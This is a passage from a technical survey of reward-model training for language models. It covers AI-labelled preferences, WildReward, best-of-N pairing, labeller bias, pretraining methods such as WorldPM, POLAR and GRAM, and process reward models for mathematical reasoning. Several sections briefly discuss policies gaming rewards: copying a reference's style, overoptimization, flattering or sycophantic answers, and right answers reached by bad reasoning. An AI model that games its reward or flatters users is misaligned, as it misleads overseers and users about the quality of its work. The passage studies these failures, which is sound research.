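The team trained reward models on 5,000 pairs that Claude models had labelled in this way. On RewardBench, these beat reward models trained on 512 human labels by 15.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 6% for the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. Compared with reward models trained on 5,000 human labels, they did slightly better for Haiku but worse for Sonnet. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models did little better than guessing, while the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. It evidently learned something from good human labels that Sonnet did not learn from labels based on its own consistency.

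Results were also mixed in reinforcement learning. An assistant trained against the self-labelled reward model matched one trained with human labels on average, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and programming. The scores came from another Claude reward model, so they don't directly measure what people prefer.

The method also cannot discover an arbitrary preference. Wen and colleagues built a test in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than chance. Developers still have to check that a model applies "helpful" in the sense they intend. Training a reward model with no preference labels at all goes a step further by removing the search for labels.

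### Reading rewards from users' replies

Chatbot users already give feedback when they point out a mistake or ask for another attempt. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) turned such replies into rewards using WildChat, a public collection of conversations. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% gave no clear feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

A language model sorted the messages into five levels, from outright rejection to clear satisfaction. The team dropped the neutral ones, except for about 12,000 it reclassified as positive because they were close to positive feedback on the same topic. This left 186,000 responses labelled from 1 to 4. The reward model estimates the chances that a response's label is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and its reward is one plus the sum of those chances. If the chances are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6. Unlike Bradley–Terry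 scores, these rewards use the same scale for all prompts.

Users often complained when a model correctly refused a dangerous request. The team found and fixed 572 labels that reflected such complaints, about 0.3% of the dataset. This correction raised the smaller reward model's accuracy at preferring proper refusals from 28.5% to 90.4%, but lowered its accuracy at preferring helpful answers to harmless requests from 97.0% to 72.0%.

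The 8-billion-parameter WildReward model scored 69.7% on the hardest part of RM-Bench, ahead of the older reward models in the comparison, but only 86.0% on RewardBench, where most of them did better. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, built on the same Qwen model, scored 70.1% and 93.7% respectively. WildReward's source of labels is therefore more impressive than its accuracy. For the same amount of data, labels from ten times as many users gave better reward models, which suggests that a wider range of users helps.

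Peng and colleagues also used WildReward to choose pairs for DPO. Scoring fresh responses during training raised Llama 3.1's average on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, while scoring a fixed set of responses in advance raised it only to 58.6. They did not report testing for sycophancy. Since the method counts continued engagement as positive, it could reward the kind of short-term satisfaction that contributed to the GPT-4o failure.

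### How the choice of pairs changes the reward

Even with cheap labels, developers must decide which responses to compare. A common method is to generate N responses, mark the best as preferred, and pair it with either the worst or another chosen at random. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the choice between these two pairings changes the learned reward function, even if every label is correct.

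Let F be the share of ordinary responses that are no better than a given response. That response wins among N if the other N − 1 are all worse, which has a probability of about F^(N−1). The Bradley–Terry reward is the logarithm of how often a response appears as preferred, relative to how often it appears as rejected. If the rejected response is an independent random draw, this gives approximately:

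r = (N − 1) log F + constant

If the rejected response is the worst of a separate set of N, the reward is approximately (N − 1) log(F/(1 − F)) plus a constant. The resulting score gaps between good, middling and poor responses are:

| Rejected response | N | Gap between 90th and 50th percentiles | Gap between 50th and 10th percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Random | 8 | 4.1 | 11.3 |
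| Worst of N | 2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Worst of N | 8 | 15.4 | 15.4 |

All four reward functions rank responses in the same order, so best-of-N sampling would select the same response with any of them. In reinforcement learning, the size of the gap between rewards also matters. When rejected responses are picked at random, a policy gains more reward for moving from poor to middling than from middling to good. In practice, the chosen and rejected responses usually come from the same set of N, in which case the formulas become accurate only as N grows.

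A larger N widens the gaps between paired responses, which makes the correct order easier to learn from few labels. But nearly every pair then includes a top response, so the reward model is trained on few comparisons between middling ones. In a simulation with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8. With real prompts, 2,048 pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at N = 2, but required twice as many generated responses. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce, as when they come from human experts, and a small N when a language model can label many pairs cheaply.

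Developers can also change the mix of responses. For safety, the important comparisons are between harmful and acceptable responses. Including more mediocre responses between these extremes widens the gap. In the team's safety experiment, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy, while adding high-scoring ones substantially reduced it.

### Biases in the labelling model

The main objection to AI feedback is that a reward model will copy the labelling model's biases and a policy will then amplify them. Collecting more labels corrects for random errors but not for these biases. If a labeller makes random mistakes on 20% of pairs, the better response still wins most of the time, so a large enough dataset will show the correct order. But if the labeller prefers confident answers whenever a question is difficult, additional labels will repeat the same mistake. Wang and colleagues, in making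 the case for HelpSteer3-Preference, point out that GPT-4 also tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it.

Supporters of AI feedback can reply that human labels are biased too. People rewarded evasive responses in Anthropic's data, and the preferred responses in the datasets behind many early reward models tended to be longer. People also often disagree with one another. When Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs, with ties allowed, GPT-4 agreed with individual students 59.7% of the time, slightly more often than the students agreed with one another, and with their majority choice 68.6% of the time.

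Averages like these can hide large errors on particular kinds of question. In the same study, the trained policy's overall win rate on 266 pairs was 64.3% according to people and 67.3% according to GPT-4. On one of the three test sets, however, its win rate was 46.3% according to people, 61.0% according to GPT-4 and 73.5% according to Claude 3. Both AI judges overrated the policy there relative to people, so combining them would not have corrected the result.

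Combining several labelling models, as Skywork-Reward-V2 does, helps when their biases differ. Human-checked examples can correct shared biases, but only those that the annotators notice. Wen and colleagues found that a reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels reached 65.2% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for one trained on ordinary human labels. They suggested that the human data used to train GPT-4o may have limited its judgement. Lee and colleagues recommend that trained human experts remain the standard in medicine, law and employment, where a biased policy could do serious harm.

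## Pretraining reward models on votes, web text and model outputs

Language models improve predictably as developers train larger ones on more text, and the text needs no labels. Preference pairs are much scarcer. Even when a language model supplies the labels, someone has to generate the responses, run the labeller and check it for bias. Several teams have therefore looked for a preference signal that already exists in bulk, so that a reward model can learn most of what it needs before it sees any labelled pairs. They have tried votes on public forums, the order of web text, and differences between language models' outputs.

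### Votes from public forums

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic added a stage called preference model pretraining between ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning on human comparisons. They took millions of pairs from Reddit, the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, and Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism, whereas fine-tuning datasets typically held thousands or tens of thousands of pairs.

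Askell and colleagues got better results from the pairs when they removed the ranking. For each pair in which A beat B, they made two new pairs. In the first, A with the tag "good" beats A with the tag "bad". In the second, B with the tag "bad" beats B with the tag "good". The model therefore learns which tag fits a text, without comparing two different texts. After fine-tuning on 500 labelled pairs, this version was about 5 percentage points more accurate than the ranked version. With 5,000 pairs, it was 2 points more accurate. They suggest that a model trained on forum rankings learns a rigid order that fine-tuning must undo, and an experiment with synthetic data supported this.

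The extra pretraining stage helped most when labels were scarce. With 500 labelled pairs, it clearly improved models of more than about a billion parameters but did not help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the gain for large models was smaller. These results are averages over summary comparisons, a sentence-completion test and five sets of ethical judgements, most of which are very different from forum threads.

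Askell and colleagues also replaced the losing Reddit comment in each pair with text from a language model. Pretraining on these pairs transferred better to sentence completion and somewhat better to summaries, possibly because both tests contain model-written text. The results on ethics were mixed.

### Fifteen million votes

The Anthropic experiments showed that pretraining reduces the number of labels needed, but not how much a reward model improves with more votes. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured this with models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. For each forum question, they sampled two answers with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) and trained on the pair with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. They counted the asker's acceptance of an answer as one more upvote.

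The choice of forum had a large effect on accuracy. With 800,000 pairs from each source, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 84.4% on RewardBench after training on Stack Exchange, 77.0% after Reddit and 69.0% after Quora. Training only on Stack Exchange's mathematics site gave 83.3%. On votes from Chatbot Arena users, the mathematics-only model was as accurate as one trained on the full mixture, so what it learned from mathematicians' votes evidently applied to ordinary chat too. The team therefore used Stack Exchange alone, collecting about 15 million pairs and training each model on them once.

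They then measured the loss on 12 test sets and found three patterns:

- **Flawed answers.** Some tests contain well-written answers with a planted error or an irrelevant reply. Loss on these fell steadily with more data, at every model size.
- **Objective knowledge.** On mathematics, code, science questions and precise instructions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any test. The 7-billion one improved on some and got worse on others, while the 72-billion one improved on all of them.
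- **Subjective preference.** On choices by Chatbot Arena users, by HelpSteer2's trained annotators and by GPT-4, loss soon stopped falling or began to rise. The 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion one.

Wang and colleagues attribute the third pattern to style. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of the pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. Accuracy then stayed level on the pairs won by longer answers and rose with the logarithm of the amount of data on the others. The model first learned to favour longer answers, then learned the exceptions. More data thus reduced length bias without the corrections that other teams have designed for it. But if the people or models who labelled a test favour long answers, a reward model that stops favouring them will score worse on that test.

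To check this, the team refitted the test predictions with extra terms for length, lists, headers and bold text. The correction made a large difference on Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 labels, and the difference grew during training. With these terms included, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one on the human labels, but not quite on GPT-4's.

Style cannot be the whole explanation, because even with the correction more data brought no improvement. On HelpSteer2, whose labels came from the most careful annotation, the correction changed almost nothing and the loss was flat as well. Overconfidence could explain some of the rise in loss elsewhere, but not the lack of improvement. For example, a model that agrees with 65% of a test's labels has an average loss of 0.65 if all its score gaps are 0.62. If further training stretches the gaps to 2, the loss rises to 0.83 although the model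 makes the same choices. The refitted predictions remove this effect by rescaling the scores, and they did not improve with more data either. Wang and colleagues leave the question open and suspect other conflicts between forum voters' preferences and those of the labellers.

More votes helped least with subjective qualities, which limits the method's usefulness. Wang and colleagues point out that developers need reward models most for these qualities, because they can already check mathematics and code with rules and tests. The team concludes that progress on subjective preference depends more on better annotation than on more pretraining data.

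Forum votes also looked noisy at first, so the team tried to clean them with existing reward models. This helped a lot on Quora but only slightly on Stack Exchange. When the team trained on only the Stack Exchange pairs where a reward model's ranking contradicted the vote, the resulting model chose the correct response on RewardBench only 16–20% of the time. They took this as a sign that the discarded votes express real preferences. But those pairs were selected because they contradicted a reward model's rankings, so a model trained on them would learn the reverse of those rankings even if the votes were noise.

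### What the votes add to labelled data

WorldPM is meant as a starting point for fine-tuning. The table shows the accuracy of 72-billion-parameter reward models fine-tuned on three datasets, without and with pretraining on votes. The scores include the correction for style.

| Fine-tuning data | Chatbot Arena choices | Code (RM-Bench) | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | 64.8 → 66.7 | 60.8 → 69.3 | 69.9 → 77.2 |
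| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 pairs | 65.1 → 66.9 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 pairs | 68.1 → 68.9 | 72.2 → 73.5 | 79.4 → 83.0 |

Pretrained reward models trained on 7,000 labelled pairs came within about three points of models trained on 800,000 pairs without pretraining. The benefit shrank as the number of labels grew, as Askell and colleagues had found on a smaller scale. Pretraining did not consistently improve the 72-billion-parameter models' scores on safety tests, and a few scores fell.

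The team also fine-tuned two reward models on its own preference data, one of them pretrained on votes, and used each to train a 32-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. Pretraining the reward model on votes improved the policy's results on all eight benchmarks. On the in-house tests, the score for code rose from 56.6 to 64.5, and the score for creative writing from 73.5 to 78.1. These tests follow the method of Arena Hard, which uses a language model as the judge, so the improvement in writing partly reflects that model's preferences.

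### Telling language models apart

Forum votes are plentiful compared with other preference data, but WorldPM still used only about 30 billion tokens, while language models train on trillions. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training task without this data limit. Its method, policy discriminative learning (POLAR), trains a reward model to recognize whether two texts came from the same language model.

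The formula behind DPO expresses a reward in terms of the starting policy and the best policy for that reward, so any reward describes how an ideal policy differs from the starting one. A model that can measure differences between policies in general should therefore need only a little more training to measure the distance from a particular ideal policy. This argument motivates the task, but it does not prove that a model that can tell policies apart will also judge well.

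Pretraining works as follows:

1. Dou and colleagues cut the opening of a text, up to 1,024 tokens long, from an ordinary pretraining corpus.
2. They pick two models at random from a pool of 184, which includes 78 checkpoints from the training of a single model. The first model writes two continuations, A₁ and A₂, and the second writes one, B.
3. The reward model reads the opening x, a reference continuation and a candidate, and outputs a score. With A₁ as the reference, it learns to score A₂ above B.

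The loss has the Bradley–Terry form:

loss = −log σ(r(x, A₁, A₂) − r(x, A₁, B))

This stage uses no human judgments, so only computing power limits the amount of data. The team generated 3.6 trillion tokens. Pretraining the 7-billion-parameter reward model took 175 hours on 912 GPUs, not counting the computation used to generate the text.

The resulting model can measure similarity but not how good a policy is, so it needs fine-tuning. For this, company staff ranked three responses to each of 150,000 prompts from best to worst. The best response became the reference, and the reward model learned to score the second-best above the worst. The labelling covered over four times as many prompts as the human rankings for InstructGPT.

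POLAR also needs a reference answer to score any response. During reinforcement learning, the policy earns reward when its responses are close to a good answer that a person or a strong model has already written. References cost money to produce, and an excellent response that differs from the reference could score poorly. In preliminary tests, Dou and colleagues found that a reference from a different prompt with similar underlying reasoning could also work, which might reduce the cost.

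### How much of POLAR's gain comes from pretraining

Dou and colleagues tested whether reward models preferred the second-best response to the third on a benchmark of 3,162 questions. Their 7-billion-parameter POLAR model, which received the best response as a reference, was right 81.0% of the time on science and technical questions, compared with 54.8% for the best of five other reward models. On creative writing it scored 85.5%, compared with 57.9%. Its average was 5.8 points above that of a WorldPM model ten times as large. The team tested the other models with and without the reference in their prompt and kept the better result. But those models had never trained on references, so the comparison favours POLAR.

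Reinforcement learning is a better test. Across 20 benchmarks, training with POLAR-7B raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score from 47.4 to 56.3, while training with the WorldPM model raised it to 49.6. The stronger Qwen2.5-32B rose from 64.5 to 70.5 with POLAR and to 67.2 with WorldPM.

The team also separated the contributions of pretraining, references and human rankings. The table gives the average score of a third policy, InternLM3-8B, after training against different reward models. Each row adds one element to the row above it.

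| What the reward model had | 1.8-billion-parameter reward model | 7-billion-parameter reward model |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model (starting policy) | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Human rankings | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Human rankings and references | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Human rankings, references and POLAR pretraining | 62.6 | 63.2 |

Pretraining contributed the most to the smaller reward model. For the larger one, it added 2.4 points, less than the human rankings did. Fine-tuning the policy to imitate the reference answers left its score at 56.4, so the gains did not come from copying good answers.

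Dou and colleagues also trained five models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters and found that the pretraining loss L followed a power law in the number of parameters N and the training compute C:

L = 0.9 × N^−0.0425

L = 2.4 × C^−0.0342

Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 3%, and using ten times the compute lowers it by about 8%. The fit is close, but the loss measures how well the reward model tells language models apart, and human preference may not follow the same curve. For example, the 1.8- and 7-billion-parameter models were about equally accurate on preference tests, although the larger one was usually better for training policies.

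POLAR may also learn to tell language models apart by their recurring phrases, typical response lengths and formatting, which might identify a model more easily than the quality of its reasoning does. Fine-tuning can train the reward model to ignore these habits, but only where the human rankings cover them. The better benchmark scores in mathematics and coding show that POLAR learns more than style. They are weaker evidence for open-ended writing, where a policy could raise its reward by copying the reference's style.

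### Rewards from the order of web text

In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) split passages of mathematical web text in two and trained a reward model to prefer each opening's true continuation to the continuations of other passages. They used no votes, rankings or generated responses.

In a batch of B passages, let s(i, j) be the score of continuation j after opening i. The true continuation is the chosen response, and the other B − 1 are rejected. The main part of the loss averages the Bradley–Terry loss over every such comparison:

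L_BT = average over i and all j ≠ i of −log σ(s(i, i) − s(i, j))

A second part, called score centring, penalizes large scores:

L_centre = average over i of [s(i, i)² + average over j ≠ i of s(i, j)²]

The total loss is L_BT + c × L_centre, where c sets the strength of the penalty. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores for a prompt, so the centring penalty is needed to fix their zero point. For example, if the chosen continuation scores 3 and the rejected ones all score −1, the penalty term is 9 + 1 = 10. Shifting the scores to 2 and −2 keeps the gap at 4 but lowers the term to 8. The penalty also discourages very wide gaps, which noisy data could otherwise produce.

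With only 11 million tokens, the method raised the average RewardBench 2 score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by up to 7.7 points. Scores rose by up to 16.1 points in mathematics and up to 5.4 in safety, which the training text did not cover. These gains are relative to a low baseline, the same model with an untrained output layer. The trained model reached only 36.2 on the benchmark, where guessing scores roughly 25. An already instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 57.0. The reported gains are the highest reached during training, and different categories can peak at different times.

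Fan and colleagues varied one part of the method at a time:

| Change | Gain on RewardBench 2, in points |
|---|---|
| Full method, with 32 passages per batch | 7.7 |
| 16 passages per batch | 6.7 |
| 8 passages per batch | 1.0 |
| Cuts only between sentences | 0.8 |
| No score centring | 6.4 |
| Lower-quality mathematical text | 5.3 |

A batch of 8 contains 56 comparisons and a batch of 32 contains 992, so larger batches give far more training signal from the same text. They also take more computation because the reward model must score every opening with every continuation.

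Whether passages could be cut mid-sentence had a surprisingly large effect. When the team allowed such cuts, a batch often contained neighbouring pieces of one document. The wrong continuations were then on the right topic, so the model had to follow the argument to reject them. Keeping sentences whole meant discarding many passages, which left batches of unrelated texts that were easy to tell apart.

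Centring mattered more for selection than for benchmark accuracy. When the reward model picked the best of up to 32 solutions to school mathematics problems, centring roughly doubled the peak gain, from 2.8 points to more than 5. Without centring, accuracy began to fall as the number of solutions grew and eventually dropped below that of a random pick. This is the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues described, here in a reward model trained on unlabelled data.

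### Coherence or preference?

It is possible to work out what this training rewards. As in Pukdee and colleagues' analysis of best-of-N pairs, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry score is the logarithm of how often a text appears as chosen relative to how often it appears as rejected. Here a continuation appears as chosen when it really follows the opening, and as rejected when it follows something else. Leaving centring aside, the ideal score is therefore:

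r(opening, continuation) = log[P(continuation | opening) / P(continuation)] + constant

A continuation that is 1,000 times more likely after this opening than in general scores 6.9 higher than one that is equally likely in both cases. The score measures how well a continuation fits the opening and has no separate term for quality. A correct proof scores higher than a wrong one only to the extent that people who write such openings tend to finish them correctly. On a good mathematics site they usually do, which may be why better text gave a better reward model. But when an opening contains a false belief, the actual continuation may well agree with it, and an insult may be followed by another insult.

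The gains outside mathematics suggest that preference benchmarks partly measure coherence. Rejected responses in these benchmarks often miss the question or contradict themselves, and a model trained to detect poor fit should catch some of them. A cleaner test of preference would use pairs of equally coherent answers that people still rank differently, such as a flattering reply and a candid one.

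Fan and colleagues ran a control for their reinforcement learning results. They trained two Llama policies with GRPO against four reward models, including their own Qwen model before it was trained on the web text. The table shows accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and the easier GSM8K.

| Reward model | 3B policy, MATH | 3B policy, GSM8K | 8B policy, MATH | 8B policy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
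| None (starting policy) | 26.8% | 78.9% | 42.3% | 87.6% |
| Qwen 7B, untrained output layer | 39.9% | 81.2% | 42.8% | 87.9% |
| Qwen 7B, trained on web text | 42.0% | 82.3% | 43.7% | 88.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3B | 43.9% | 81.9% | 46.5% | 88.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 41.9% | 83.3% | 44.7% | 88.2% |

The trained reward model beat the untrained one every time, so it learned something useful from the web text. But for the smaller policy on MATH, the untrained output layer accounts for 13.1 of the 15.2 points gained. Most of that gain must come from the training procedure, or from features of the Qwen model that are useful even through a random layer. Matching Skywork-Reward-V2 on such a test is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. On MATH with the larger policy, where the untrained layer helped little, both Skywork models were clearly ahead.

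### Unlabelled pairs for reward models that answer in words

The methods so far produce scalar reward models, which output a number. A generative reward model outputs text instead. In the simplest version, a language model takes a prompt and two responses and outputs "A" or "B" to indicate the better response. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) pretrained such a model on unlabelled responses.

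In the first stage, the model learns to write both responses from the prompt alone. The team argues that this teaches it how responses relate to prompts and how two responses to one prompt can differ. In the second stage, it learns to name the better response from labelled pairs. The team used 400,000 pairs from a public preference dataset and hid the labels during the first stage. The experiment therefore simulates unlabelled data and does not show how well the method works on pairs that nobody has selected for comparison.

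The second stage also uses label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain. This is the soft-label loss from Constitutional AI with every label set to 90%. If d is the model's raw score for the correct letter minus its score for the other letter, the loss simplifies to:

loss = −log σ(d) + 0.1d

This is the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty on large gaps, and it is lowest at a gap of log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2.

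On RewardBench, an 8-billion-parameter GRAM model scored 85.1%. With the same labelled data, a scalar reward model scored 74.1% and an ordinary generative one 80.0%. Label smoothing alone raised the generative model's score to 80.7%, so most of the remaining gain probably comes from the first stage.

GRAM also needs fewer labels for a new task. After fine-tuning on 3,000 summary comparisons, it was 75.6% accurate, compared with 77.8% for a reward model trained on all 92,000. Pretraining on unlabelled data helped more when the data was relevant to the task. With 5,000 labelled summaries, a model scored 56.5% without pretraining, 67.4% after pretraining on pairs that excluded summaries, and 74.7% after pretraining on summaries alone.

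### Self-training with written reasons

*GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to reward models that generate an explanation before a verdict. People rarely write down reasons for their choices, so the team trained a separate model to generate them, using 40,500 HelpSteer3 examples with human-written feedback. Given a prompt, two responses and the label, this model generates an argument for that label.

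The team samples several arguments for each pair and keeps the one most specific to that pair. An argument's score is minus the ratio of its log probability given the pair and label to its log probability on its own. If these are −40 and −100, the score is −0.4. A stock argument that would be plausible anywhere might have −40 and −50, for a score of −0.8, so the team would keep the first argument.

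This model first wrote reasons for a million labelled pairs, and the team trained the initial reward model on this data. They then ran three rounds of self-training, each with 500,000 new unlabelled pairs from Stack Exchange. In each round, the reward model labelled the pairs, the reason-writing model wrote reasons for those labels, and the team retrained the reward model on all the data so far. To limit errors, they took a majority vote over several runs and dropped low-confidence labels. Finally, they fine-tuned the reward model on the human-written HelpSteer3 reasons.

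The 8-billion-parameter version scored 85.7% on RM-Bench and 81.0% on JudgeBench. An ordinary generative reward model trained on the same labelled pairs scored 79.2% and 76.9%. The gain combines the effects of written reasons, human feedback and unlabelled pairs, so it does not measure the effect of the unlabelled pairs alone.

Self-training can also reinforce the reward model's biases, because the model that writes reasons always justifies the label it is given. If the reward model confidently labels a flattering answer as better, the next round of training will include a fluent justification for that choice. Voting and confidence thresholds remove unstable labels, but they miss a consistent bias because the labels it produces are stable.

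The table lists what each method needs. "Labelled" data includes data labelled by GPT-4 rather than people, as in UltraFeedback and some of the other public datasets.

| Method | Pretraining data | Labels that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues | Millions of pairs from forums and Wikipedia edits | 500 to 5,000 pairs per task in the main tests |
| WorldPM | 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange votes | 7,000 to 800,000 pairs for fine-tuning |
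| POLAR | 3.6 trillion tokens written by 184 models | 150,000 human rankings of three responses, and a reference answer for every prompt it scores |
| Fan and colleagues | 11 million tokens of mathematical web text | None for training |
| GRAM | 400,000 response pairs with labels hidden | 400,000 labelled pairs, then a few thousand for each new task |
| GRAM-R² | 1.5 million unlabelled pairs | 1 million labelled pairs, and 40,500 with human-written reasons |

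## Scoring reasoning steps and checking final answers

A solution to a mathematics problem can run to dozens of steps, and the reward models described so far would give the whole solution a single score. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, call this an outcome-level reward. It provides very little training signal, since one number covers every token in the solution. It also doesn't show which steps earned the score, a difficulty known as credit assignment. If the score depends only on the final answer, it rewards solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

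### One problem scored in two ways

Suppose a café pays $40 for 8 trays of 15 eggs. Twelve eggs break, and the café turns the rest into three-egg omelettes, which it sells for $5 each. What is its profit? Here are three solutions, with the wrong calculations in bold.

| Step | Solution A | Solution B | Solution C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Eggs bought | 8 × 15 = 120 | 8 × 15 = 120 | **8 × 15 = 130** |
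| 2. Eggs left | 120 − 12 = 108 | 120 − 12 = 108 | **130 − 12 = 108** |
| 3. Omelettes | 108 ÷ 3 = 36 | 108 ÷ 3 = 36 | 108 ÷ 3 = 36 |
| 4. Sales | 36 × 5 = 180 | **36 × 5 = 160** | 36 × 5 = 180 |
| 5. Profit | 180 − 40 = 140 | 160 − 40 = 120 | 180 − 40 = 140 |
| Outcome score | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Step scores | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

A step score here records whether everything up to that point is correct, so it stays at 0 after the first mistake.

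If the three solutions form a GRPO group, the outcome scores give A and C an advantage of 0.71 each and B an advantage of −1.41. Every token in a solution gets that solution's advantage, so the update makes B's three correct steps less likely and C's two errors more likely. Over many problems, some of these mistaken updates average out, because correct steps appear more often in solutions that reach the correct answer. But the outcome score never penalizes an error that leaves the final answer unchanged.

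A process reward model scores each step instead. To rank whole solutions, developers have to combine the step scores, and the method they choose can change the ranking. Multiplying the scores favours short solutions. If each step has a 97% chance of being correct, a five-step solution gets 0.86 and a twenty-step solution gets 0.54. Taking the lowest step score gives both solutions 0.97.

### Human labels for every step

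*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, and used grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset. DeepMind had annotators mark the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels.

The two approaches produced similar numbers of wrong answers. When a reward model picked the best of 96 samples, a policy trained by reinforcement learning on final answers got 16.6% of problems wrong, compared with 14.8% for one trained to imitate human solutions step by step. But among solutions with the right answer, 12.4% of the first policy's contained a reasoning error, compared with 4.4% of the second's. These reasoning error rates are rough because raters often disagreed. The 12.4% figure would be 2.1% if both raters had to report an error, and 22.8%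 if one report were enough.

Uesato and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that a reward model trained only on whether solutions reached the right answer made predictions that agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the answer labels. Using this model instead of the final-answer check as the reward in reinforcement learning cut the rate of reasoning errors from 12.4% to 5.5%. A learned reward can therefore be a better guide to reasoning than the check that supplied its labels, though Uesato and colleagues warned that the effect might be specific to this dataset.

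In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. Annotators marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To avoid labelling obvious failures, the team mostly showed annotators solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current process reward model. In a smaller simulation, this kind of selection made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

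The process reward model chose among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem and picked a correct one for 78.2% of a 500-problem sample from MATH, a dataset of competition problems. It beat both majority voting and an outcome reward model, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On recent science and mathematics exams, it picked the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for majority voting.

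The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer comparison, using the large process reward model to label the same solutions for small models. The small models trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every dataset size. The team did not train a policy against either kind of model, so the result concerns selecting solutions, which puts less optimisation pressure on a reward model than reinforcement learning does.

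### Step labels from rollouts

Few developers can afford 800,000 expert judgements. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with a statistical estimate. They defined a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. To label a step, a language model called the completer continues the solution from that point N times. Each continuation is a rollout. If c of the N rollouts end in the known answer, there are two possible labels:

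soft label = c / N

hard label = 1 if c is at least 1, otherwise 0

With N = 8, Math-Shepherd labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems without human step labels. Training Mistral-7B with PPO and a reward after each step raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. PPO with an outcome reward model reached 81.8% and 31.3%.

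Both estimates are noisy. When half of all possible continuations succeed, a soft label from eight rollouts has a standard error of 0.18. A hard label is 1 if any of the N rollouts succeeds, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that one rollout succeeds. If a step is wrong but the completer recovers from it 5% of the time, the step gets a good label 19% of the time with four rollouts, 34% with eight and 96% with 64. With more rollouts, fewer correct steps in hard problems are labelled bad, but more wrong steps are labelled good. This fits Math-Shepherd's manual check of 160 steps, in which hard labels were 86% accurate with four rollouts and became less accurate as N increased.

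Rollouts also take a lot of computation. Labelling 440,000 five-step solutions with eight rollouts per step would take 17.6 million continuations. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how an earlier method, OmegaPRM, reduces this number. Since training needs only the first wrong step, OmegaPRM tests the middle of a solution, discards the half that cannot contain the first error, and repeats. A 16-step solution then needs about four tests instead of 16.

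### Future success and present correctness

In the café example, Solution C's second step is wrong, but it brings the running total back to 108. Almost every competent rollout from there will reach $140, so the step gets a good label however many rollouts the developer runs. The estimate accurately measures the chance of reaching the correct final answer from that step, rather than whether the step itself is correct.

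Alibaba's Qwen team ran into this problem while building its own process reward models. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared reward models trained on labels from rollouts, from a language model that judged each step, and from people. They tested each model by having it pick one of eight solutions and by running it on ProcessBench, where the model must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones.

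| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Accuracy of chosen answers | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the label sources in opposite orders. When a model picks one of eight solutions, only the final answer is scored, so the model isn't penalised for overlooking bad steps. On this test, none of the three models beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%. On solutions with right answers but wrong steps, a model trained on the Math-Shepherd data located the error 3.8% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the same base model trained on human labels. Several public process reward models also gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that they had mostly learned to grade the answer.

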